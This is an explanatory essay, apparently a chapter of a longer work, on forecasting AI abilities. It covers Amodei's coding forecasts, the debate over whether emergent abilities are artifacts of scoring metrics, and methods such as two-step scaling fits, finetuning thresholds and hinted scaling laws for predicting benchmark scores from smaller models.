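This measure was already in use in 2022, when Microsoft's *How AI makes developers’ lives easier* reported that Copilot suggested about 35 percent of the code in popular languages among regular users of the preview. That figure leaves out everyone who didn't use Copilot, so it can't be compared directly with a share of all code. An interviewer for Cerebral Valley gave a different kind of figure, saying that 95 percent of OpenAI's engineers used Codex, by then the name of a coding agent. An engineer can use an agent every day and still write most of the code, so this figure doesn't show how much code the agent wrote.

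Patel's main objection was that the share of lines is a poor measure of progress even if everyone agrees on the count. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, already write all of those instructions, and nobody concludes that they have replaced programmers. He also didn't see the flood of new software one would expect if programming had become dramatically cheaper.

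Amodei agreed that 90 percent of lines was "a very weak criterion", and complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90 percent fewer engineers. He set out a series of milestones, each harder than the one before:

1. AI writes 90 percent of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90 percent of the whole job, including testing, setting up computing environments and writing memos.
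4. AI does everything that software engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

The first milestone is a weak one. Suppose an engineer spends a third of the week writing code, and an AI takes over 90 percent of that work, and none of its code needs checking or correction. The engineer saves 30 percent of the week and can do about 1.4 times as much work. That is a big gain, but much smaller than the tenfold gain a reader might infer from "90 percent".

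By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, and agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The forecast therefore looks more accurate about the direction of programming than about the timing. Amodei went further in early 2026, when he expected AI to do software engineering from end to end in one or two years, or between early 2027 and early 2028, barring major disruptions such as a war over Taiwan.

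### Why a number was possible by 2025

In 2019, nobody had seen a language model write code. A forecaster would have had to guess that models would learn to do it from text that wasn't chosen to teach them coding. In March 2025, Amodei was extending a trend by a few months. He could watch his own engineers hand more of their work to models, and he knew which models Anthropic was about to release.

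Programming also suits the training methods companies had adopted by then. The same tests that let Chen and colleagues grade Codex automatically can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a company that wants a model to program better can generate more problems and train for longer. Amodei told Patel that performance on a wide variety of such tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time. He was very confident about work that a computer can check, and a little less sure about planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4 that it could predict some HumanEval results from smaller models.

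None of this relied on the 2020 scaling laws for text. Amodei's advantage in 2025 was that he ran a company that trained models to code and used them every day, which may also explain where he went wrong. He acknowledged to Patel that individual developers and startups adopt a tool like Claude Code many months before a large food company, which first needs legal approval and has to set it up for its staff. His forecast was fairly accurate for the early adopters, but most programmers don't work at companies like Anthropic.

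## Are sudden jumps in ability real, or produced by the way scores are computed?

In 2025, Amodei could make a numerical forecast about coding because he had watched models get better at it for years. Other abilities seemed to appear suddenly. Models of increasing size all did about as well as random guessing, and then a larger one could do the task. If abilities arrive like this, nobody could have forecast them from smaller models, and scaling proponents had a good reason not to try. But in 2023, three researchers at Stanford argued that most of these jumps came from the way people had scored the answers.

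### The survey of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the best-known survey of sudden jumps in ability, calls an ability emergent if only larger models have it and extrapolating from smaller ones would not have predicted it. Calling an ability emergent therefore means claiming both that it arrives abruptly and that its arrival is a surprise.

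The standard example of a sudden jump is GPT-3's three-digit addition. Accuracy was under 1 percent for models below 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, where guessing earns 25 percent. Ganguli and colleagues report that every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent, while the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60 percent. Since the largest model is more than 46 times the size of the small ones, we can't tell from these figures whether the ability appeared suddenly or grew steadily in between.

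Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases from earlier work. Here are some of the sizes at which they say models first did clearly better than chance:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| MMLU (30 subjects) | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
| MMLU (all 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
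| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU (26 subjects) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Word in Context (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | PaLM | 540 billion |

The size at which an ability appears can vary. Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but used about as much training compute. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data. Training models to follow instructions seemed at first to help only above about 68 billion parameters, but another team later made it work with 11 billion.

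GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, the last row of the table, and its scores stayed flat as the model grew. Brown and colleagues were among the strongest believers in scale, but they suggested that GPT-3's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without that change, after Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

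### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues had considered whether the scoring method could explain the jumps. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was falling in small models whose scores were still flat. But they thought this was an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

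Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo took the idea much further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Their argument starts from a model whose loss on each token of the answer falls smoothly as it grows. The probability *p* that it gives to the right token therefore rises smoothly too. If an answer has *n* tokens and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right, then:

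probability that the whole answer is right ≈ p^n

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.60 | 8% | 2 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

If only perfect answers count, the score barely rises while *p*, the probability of getting each token right, doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, and then it climbs steeply. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. This count is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, and it equals about *n* × (1 − *p*) for an answer of *n* tokens. They acknowledge that the tokens of a real answer aren't independent, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

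Small tests make the effect worse. In the first row, the model answers about one question in 400 correctly, so it will probably score zero on a 100-question test and look incapable.

Multiple-choice tests distort scores in a different way. A model gets full credit if it gives the right option more probability than any other, and otherwise gets nothing. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 10 to 49 percent leaves the score at zero, but a further rise to 51 percent brings full credit. This explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole test. If models started getting different questions right at different model sizes, the average over thousands of questions would rise gradually. A sharp rise in the average means that models started getting many questions right at about the same size, which the scoring rule doesn't explain.

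Amodei had seen this hidden progress in practice. In 2023 he told Patel that a model's chance of adding correctly "shoots up all of a sudden". But long before the model gets the sum right, he said, the probability it assigns to the right answer climbs from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. He concluded that in many cases "there's some continuous process going on behind the scenes", and said he didn't understand it at all.

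GPT-3's addition scores roughly fit this picture. If all the sums are equally hard, an accuracy of 8 percent corresponds to a loss of 2.53 nats on the whole answer, and 80 percent corresponds to 0.22 nats. A power law through these two points implies about half a percent accuracy at 6 billion parameters, which agrees with the reported figure of under 1 percent. This is a weak check, because a power law can fit any two such points, but it shows that the jump is compatible with a smooth decline in loss.

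However, the loss on these arithmetic answers fell by about 91 percent between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, while the scaling law for model size implies a fall of only about 18 percent in the average loss on text. Even if arithmetic improved smoothly, nobody could have predicted the rate of improvement from the scaling law.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on arithmetic, using the models that OpenAI then offered to the public. Each prompt gave two worked examples and asked the model to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. When the researchers counted only perfect answers, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved smoothly. They also added many more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often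 than chance.

This result is convincing evidence that the small models were more capable than they had seemed. It is less convincing evidence that ability rises smoothly with size, because only four sizes were available: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, and without any models in between, the result can't show whether ability rose gradually over that range.

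The second test used BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed a possible jump. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92 percent of the cases used either exact match with the correct answer or multiple-choice grade. BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways, which makes the lack of jumps under the other metrics stronger evidence that jumps depend on the metric. The 92 percent figure alone would mean little if most tasks used those two metrics anyway.

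Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grading, and the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the truth, so it improves when a model raises its probability for the right option from 10 to 49 percent.

For the third test, they tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained networks to compress and reconstruct small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of photographs reconstructed to within a fixed error rose sharply. Similarly, networks that classified handwritten characters seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they were scored only on whether they classified every character in a sequence correctly.

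The vision experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but they can't show that it created any particular jump in a language model. In the discussion section of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues say that the cases reported so far were probably a product of the analysis, but that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

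### Partial credit and its critics

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact correctness is often what people want. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it is a poor measure of whether the model can add. This is a good reason to care about exact match, and a jump in exact-match scores affects users. But it doesn't answer the claim that a better measurement would have let researchers predict the jump.

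*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, makes the same point with an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. A coach who measured the height of the jumps could predict the breakthrough. But many real tasks require a chain of steps that must all be right. If nobody knows the steps until a model has solved the task, there is no way to measure partial progress beforehand.

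Branwen objected that researchers picked the smoother metrics after seeing the results, because they wanted to explain the jumps away. The people who designed the BIG-bench tasks had chosen accuracy and exact match before they saw any results, and without trying to produce jumps. Almost any curve will look straight after a suitable transformation, so finding that transformation in hindsight is no evidence that anybody could have picked it beforehand.

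The AI forecasting researcher Matthew Barnett answered that partial credit is a natural idea, and that someone who had never heard of emergence might well have wanted it. Schools mark answers right or wrong partly because it takes little effort and because teachers can't see how probable a student thinks each answer is. Barnett also predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would continue to show smooth progress on most benchmarks.

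Barnett is right that these metrics weren't invented for this debate. The Brier score, for example, comes from a 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts. But Branwen's point about forecasting still holds. A forecaster has to choose a metric before seeing the large model's results and know how a given score on it translates into correct answers.

Wei agreed that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it let researchers predict exact-match scores, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. He also noted that the substitute isn't always smooth. When models transliterate from the International Phonetic Alphabet, a notation for speech sounds, even their loss on the right answer breaks sharply from its earlier trend. Researchers have since developed methods that use smaller models to forecast some scores, so Wei's first point is weaker than it was in 2023.

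All three Stanford researchers later helped explain why benchmark scores are so hard to predict from scale. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score tracked its training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. The share fell to about 40 percent when they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, and lower still when they used accuracy.

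Forecasting accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard because it requires predicting the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2 percent and the only other option 1 percent, with the rest going to unlisted text. A larger model gives them 4 and 6 percent. The probability of the right answer has doubled, in line with a smooth trend, but the larger model gets the question wrong. Switching to the Brier score didn't solve this problem, because that score also depends on the wrong options' probabilities.

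### Jumps under continuous metrics

Barnett's prediction has had mixed results. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models with a variant of the Brier score that depends only on how much of the probability given to the listed options goes to the right answer. With this score, performance on questions in Persian improved smoothly, but performance on MMLU and arithmetic still stayed flat for a long stretch and then rose sharply.

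Wu and Lo found that two opposing trends roughly canceled out during the flat stretch. When they grouped the questions by difficulty, models got better at the easy ones and then worse, while they got steadily worse at the hard ones before improving. Overall performance stayed flat until models started to improve on both kinds of question. One hard question asks what the second law of thermodynamics says heat doesn't flow from. Small models gave an average probability of 18 percent to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29 percent to "hot to cold without external energy", which would fit better if the question didn't contain "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks negation can do worse on this question than one that knows no physics.

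Wu and Lo called a question hard if the models below the jump had done badly on it, so part of the decline among those models may be an artifact of the grouping, though the grouping doesn't explain the later recovery.

Du, Zeng and colleagues challenged the Stanford argument most directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They varied the amount of training and compared the models' scores on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the tasks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the GSM8K math problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about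 2.2, and then began to climb.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous metrics. The average probability of the right answer stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only toward 0.75, the score a model gets by assigning 25 percent probability to each of four options. A model that confidently picks options at random scores much worse, so it can improve its score just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers.

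These results are good evidence that some thresholds don't depend on the metric. But they cover only two benchmarks of the same type, because Du and colleagues didn't rescore the math problems. Scores also rise gradually after the bend in the curve, rather than jumping from failure to success.

A threshold like this would let a forecaster turn a predicted loss into a predicted ability. Someone who knew that exam performance begins to improve at a loss of 2.2 could use a scaling law to estimate how much compute it would take to reach that loss. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models past it. It also depends on the training text and how that text is split into tokens, so it can't be assumed to hold for another company's models. Du and colleagues warn that there is no guarantee of further thresholds at larger scales.

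### The luck of the seed

Most scaling curves include only one model of each size, since training several would cost too much. Training starts from random parameter values set by a number called the seed. If results vary with the seed, a curve with one model per size can be misleading.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition, using 200 random seeds at each size. The training problems had numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test problems had 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a curve drawn from one run at each size could show either steady improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seed.

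Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of learning an ability at the smallest of three sizes, 50 percent at the middle size and 80 percent at the largest. A company that trains one model at each size has a 32 percent chance of seeing only the largest model learn the ability. It would then probably report that the ability emerges at the largest size, even though the smallest model could also have learned it.

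The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss, so the scoring rule had not created them. There was also a real threshold in the number of layers. No single-layer model learned to handle longer numbers, however wide it was, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But most runs still failed until the models were larger.

They found a similar split in real language models, although the setup was artificial. They took Qwen2.5, an openly released model from Alibaba, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. They did this 80 times for each model size and mixture. When a tenth of the text was exam questions, some copies of the 500-million-parameter model never recovered the multiple-choice format and scored near zero, while others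 did at least as well as guessing. All the copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered it. This shows that chance can determine whether a damaged model relearns a format, but not that it determines which abilities a frontier model acquires.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoided this problem by studying ordinary training runs of Pythia, a family of open models. They had ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated string of digits. All ten runs learned it at each of the two largest sizes, but some runs of smaller models never did. In the runs that learned it, the probability of the right digit stayed very low and then rose sharply. The timing of this rise varied with the random seed, but it came earlier on average in larger models.

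The change coincided with attention heads learning which tokens to attend to, for example the token after an earlier copy of the current one. When the team imposed the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads on the model from just before the change, that earlier model showed most of the ability, so it evidently already had the rest of what it needed.

Seeds matter much less for performance in general. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of Pythia models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, found language modeling largely stable from run to run, with some exceptions. Wang and colleagues had also found that the loss on a given token falls at about the same point in repeated runs. Baherwani and colleagues may have found larger differences between seeds because each of their tasks depends on a few attention heads. If so, a forecast of such an ability in a single run can at best be a probability.

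### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

Wang and colleagues' measurements of single tokens suggested that many abrupt drops in loss can add up to a smooth overall curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of why the sum would follow a power law. It assumes that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. In this theory, a model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

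They also assume that usefulness follows a power law, so that the *k*-th most common quantum matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). A model that has learned the first *n* quanta still pays a penalty on every token that needs one of the others. Adding up those shares gives:

loss above the minimum ∝ n^(−α)

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with twice as many parameters learns twice as many quanta, and the loss follows a power law in model size. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, the 2,000th quantum would come up about 47 percent as often as the 1,000th, and doubling the number of quanta would lower the reducible loss by 5 percent. Each quantum is a skill that the model learns in a jump, but learning one skill changes the total loss too little to notice.

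Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks, each of which required checking whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. The networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss followed a smooth power law.

Real language models fit the theory less well. In the Pythia models, the loss on a few tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions depend on several quanta. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any gradual improvement can be described as a series of small jumps.

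Researchers still use and revise the theory. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a new scaling law for models that train repeatedly on limited text. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with longer training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that a sudden improvement on a task doesn't show whether the model learned one reusable skill or several partial ones together.

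The theory implies that jumps could be predictable. If a skill matters for one token in a million and a model needs 10,000 examples to learn it, the model will learn it after about 10 billion tokens. Nobody has a list of the skills, their frequencies and the number of examples each requires, so for now such forecasts are possible only in principle.

### Smoothness and predictability

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and inside models during training.

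For judging what scaling proponents knew, however, the shape of the curve matters less than whether anyone could have predicted it from smaller models. The 2022 definition of emergence combined these two questions, which makes them easy to confuse. Wei separated them in his reply to critics who said that any curve would look smooth if it included enough model sizes. He said they might be right, but that someone who had only the flat part of the curve still could not have predicted the rise.

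Three-digit addition shows how a curve can be smooth in hindsight without having been predictable. The power law through GPT-3's two scores can't extend down to GPT-2, because at 1.5 billion parameters it implies a loss of 19 nats per answer, and picking at random from the about 2,000 possible sums would give a loss of only 7.6. The real curve must therefore be much flatter among small models, and a forecaster in 2019 who had only GPT-2 and its smaller versions would have seen mostly the flat part. They would also have had to think of testing arithmetic, and to look at probabilities instead of scores.

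A jump can also be predictable. Induction heads form abruptly during training, yet the formula from Aoyama and colleagues gives a good estimate of when. GPT-3's improvement on addition would look like a jump on an ordinary chart, but someone who had measured half a percent accuracy at 6 billion parameters and 8 percent at 13 billion could have fitted the same power law and forecast about 80 percent for the full model.

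The metric argument therefore partly weakens the proponents' excuse for not predicting specific abilities. From the middle of the GPT-3 family upward, arithmetic results showed signs of progress that a careful forecaster could have used, but the proponents didn't make those forecasts. In a 2023 conversation, Amodei acknowledged that the probability of a right answer climbs long before a model produces it, yet he still called specific abilities "very hard to predict".

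## Can specific abilities be forecast from smaller models?

Two of the smaller GPT-3 models already got a few three-digit sums right, which was enough to forecast roughly how well the full model would add. Researchers have since tried to turn this kind of forecast into a general method. It works best for abilities that small models already have to a small degree. Forecasting is much harder for tasks on which every small model does no better than chance, and most of the recent work is about these tasks.

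### The two-step method

A scaling law gives a loss, not a test score, so the usual method fits two curves. One relates compute to loss:

L = A × C^(−α) + E

Here C is the compute, E is the irreducible loss, and the forecaster gets A and α by fitting the small models. The other curve relates the loss to the score on one particular test. For a multiple-choice test, a common choice is an S-shaped curve that starts at the score a guesser would get:

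score = b + (1 − b) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

In this formula, b is the score from guessing, k sets how steeply the score rises, and L₀ is the loss at which a model scores halfway between guessing and perfect. The forecaster estimates the large model's loss from its compute, then its score from that loss. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a paper on cleaning web text, uses the method to compare training datasets without training a large model on each one.

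The invented example below uses a four-option test. Compute is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 of them.

| Compute | Loss in nats | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.70 | 25% |
| 10^20 | 2.40 | 29% |
| 10^21 | 2.19 | 47% |

These losses fit a curve with an irreducible loss of 1.70 and a remainder that shrinks by 30 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, from 1.00 to 0.70 to 0.49. At 10^23 FLOPs the remainder is 0.24, so the predicted loss is 1.94. The scores fit an S-curve with k = 10 and L₀ = 2.1, which predicts a score of 87 percent at that loss.

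Now suppose the test is harder, and all three models score about 25 percent. If it has 500 questions, luck alone typically moves a guesser's score by about 2 points. All of these S-curves are then compatible with the results:

| k | L₀ | Score at 10^21 | Score at 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 27% | 83% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 26% | 40% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 25% | 26% |

The forecaster may know the large model's loss exactly and still have no idea whether it will pass the test.

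Even when small models beat chance, an error in the predicted loss leads to an error in the predicted score. On the easier test, a final loss of 1.99 instead of 1.94 would mean a score of 81 percent instead of 87. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compared the two-step method with fitting scores directly to compute, using models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs to predict the scores of larger ones. The two-step method often fitted the small models better but predicted the large ones worse, which the paper attributes to compounding errors.

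Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss do about equally well whatever their size. This gives predicting abilities from loss a practical advantage, since forecasters can use partly trained models as extra data points. According to the review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), the relationship between loss and ability also holds across different architectures and even tokenizers, as long as the training data stays the same. A curve fitted to one company's models may therefore be wrong for another's if they were trained on different data.

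### GPT-4 and HumanEval

In the best-known successful forecast, OpenAI skipped the loss and predicted GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval, the set of 164 short Python problems. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted a power law:

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempted programs that work. A small model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will usually fail it on an ordinary test. The test hides the kind of progress that the metric argument is about, but forecasters can still extrapolate from the pass rate.

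The approach doesn't work if a model never solves a problem, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. OpenAI published a chart only for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

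OpenAI registered these forecasts before GPT-4 had finished training, using only information available before training. It published them with the results in March 2023, so outsiders have to take its word for the timing. Even so, they count as quantified ability forecasts and are much better documented than anything from the GPT-3 period.

OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval problems, but it published no prediction of the figure people usually quote, the 67 percent of HumanEval that GPT-4 solved. An average of logarithms depends heavily on the hardest problems. A model with pass rates of 90 percent and 1 percent on two problems gets the same average as a model with about 9.5 percent on both, although the first model's programs work almost five times as often.

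OpenAI also described a task on which extrapolation from smaller models would have failed. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than by how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Finetuning small models to find the threshold

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the case OpenAI had excluded, in which no available model can do the task. They found that finetuning on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and in still weaker ones as the number of examples grows. A forecaster can measure how capable a model must be for the ability to appear after finetuning on different numbers of examples, then extrapolate to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

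They assumed that the score stays flat until the loss falls to some threshold and then rises in a straight line. The threshold depends on the number of finetuning examples, D:

threshold = k × (log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are fitted constants. They fitted the formula to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, an open model family, and checked the prediction against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how much more compute went into the first model that showed the ability than into the best model used in the earliest successful fit.

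| Task | Reach in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. This margin is generous because, by the GPT-3 formula, 0.1 nats near GPT-3's loss corresponds to about 3.5 times the compute, which is close to the furthest ahead the method can forecast. Many of the errors were smaller, but the method predicts only where improvement starts, not how good the model will become.

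They also forecast performance on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 percent of the problems. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this forecast because no LLaMA 2 model was close to that size.

### Why wrong answers matter

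On multiple-choice tests, a forecaster also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options, which can shift even when the right answer's probability follows a smooth trend. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these shifts don't cancel out over thousands of questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only when one of them can compete with the right answer, so there is no reason for the gains and losses to balance.

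Schaeffer and colleagues found that the right and wrong options on multiple-choice questions tended to gain probability together as compute increased, perhaps because larger models are better at recognizing what an answer should look like. But among questions where the right option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend for every option of every question, but leave open whether such trends could be extrapolated accurately.

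### Averages are easier than single tasks

Average performance over many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If forecasts for 46 tasks are each off by about 10 points in unrelated directions, the forecast of their average is off by only about 1.5 points. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work that found clearer trends in results combined over dozens of benchmarks than in individual ones. But an average measures general capability, so even an accurate forecast of it may not show whether the next model will be able to do a specific task such as addition.

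In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed the data from that earlier work separately for each of its 46 tasks. Only 18 (39 percent) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated wildly, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

Small changes in the setup could also change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that shared some tasks and found that CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell irregularly in one but followed a clean curve in the other. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer options. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, models trained on two web datasets followed the same curve when loss was measured on ordinary web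 text, but one dataset looked much better than the other when loss was measured on code.

The share of tasks that can be forecast could be higher than 39 percent. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task with a clear S-curve could fail. Some tasks may also show no trend because the models tested are too similar. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's models showed no trend, but the other project's models, which covered a wider range of losses, did. Still, a forecaster who assumed a smooth trend for a task picked at random from this list would have been wrong more often than right.

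### How far ahead the forecasts reach

Other recent studies have measured how quickly forecasts get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the target grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, for GSM8K, forecasts from compute were reliable only if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Forecasts of the chance of solving a problem at least once in 10,000 attempts required closer to a thirtieth.

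A measure designed for the task can make forecasts more accurate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) followed a single training run of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It used the first 80,000 training steps to predict scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. On HellaSwag, the forecast based on loss had a typical error of 9 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the one based on a task-specific measure. Both curves fit the early part of the run well, so the quality of the fit did not reveal that the loss-based forecast would overshoot.

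Specific abilities are easier to forecast for models that have only learned to predict text. Released models usually get further training, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which this training often brought out latent abilities. As a result, models trained with similar compute can perform very differently.

The Delphi models, trained by the open research project Marin, show how much harder abilities are to forecast than loss. Marin registered a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance, using 300 times less compute than that model's training run, and the forecast was accurate to within 0.2 percent. The same approach didn't work directly for MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, because models below about 10^21 FLOPs scored near chance. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one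 of the models, the team instead extrapolated the probabilities of correct answers and converted them into scores with a curve fitted to other organizations' models. This is a sensible method, but a forecaster at the frontier can't use it, because it requires other models that can already do the tasks.

### Giving small models hints

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to learn more from the small models themselves. They made a test easier by a controlled amount, for example by showing the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. At hint level 0 the model sees the original problem, and at 0.5 it sees half the words of the solution. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOPs solved at most about 2 percent of GSM8K without help. With half the words visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOPs upward scored above 7 percent.

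More help turned out to act much like more compute. In its simplest form, their formula is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁ × log₁₀ C + β₂ × H + β₃))

Here H is the hint level and the three βs are fitted constants. If β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 4, a hint level of 0.5 adds 2 to the exponent, the same as a hundredfold increase in compute. A model of 10^20 FLOPs given half the solution should therefore score like a model of 10^22 FLOPs given none. By varying the hints, a forecaster can trace parts of the curve that small models can't reach unaided. Setting H to 0 gives the forecast for a large model on the original test. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling to the curve.

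The most accurate Delphi forecasts used a different kind of hint. Van Adrichem and colleagues mixed each model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model that had the solution in its prompt. They forecast the 10^23-FLOP model's GSM8K score, 25.9 percent, to within 3 points using models of up to 10^20 FLOPs. A standard curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10^22 FLOPs.

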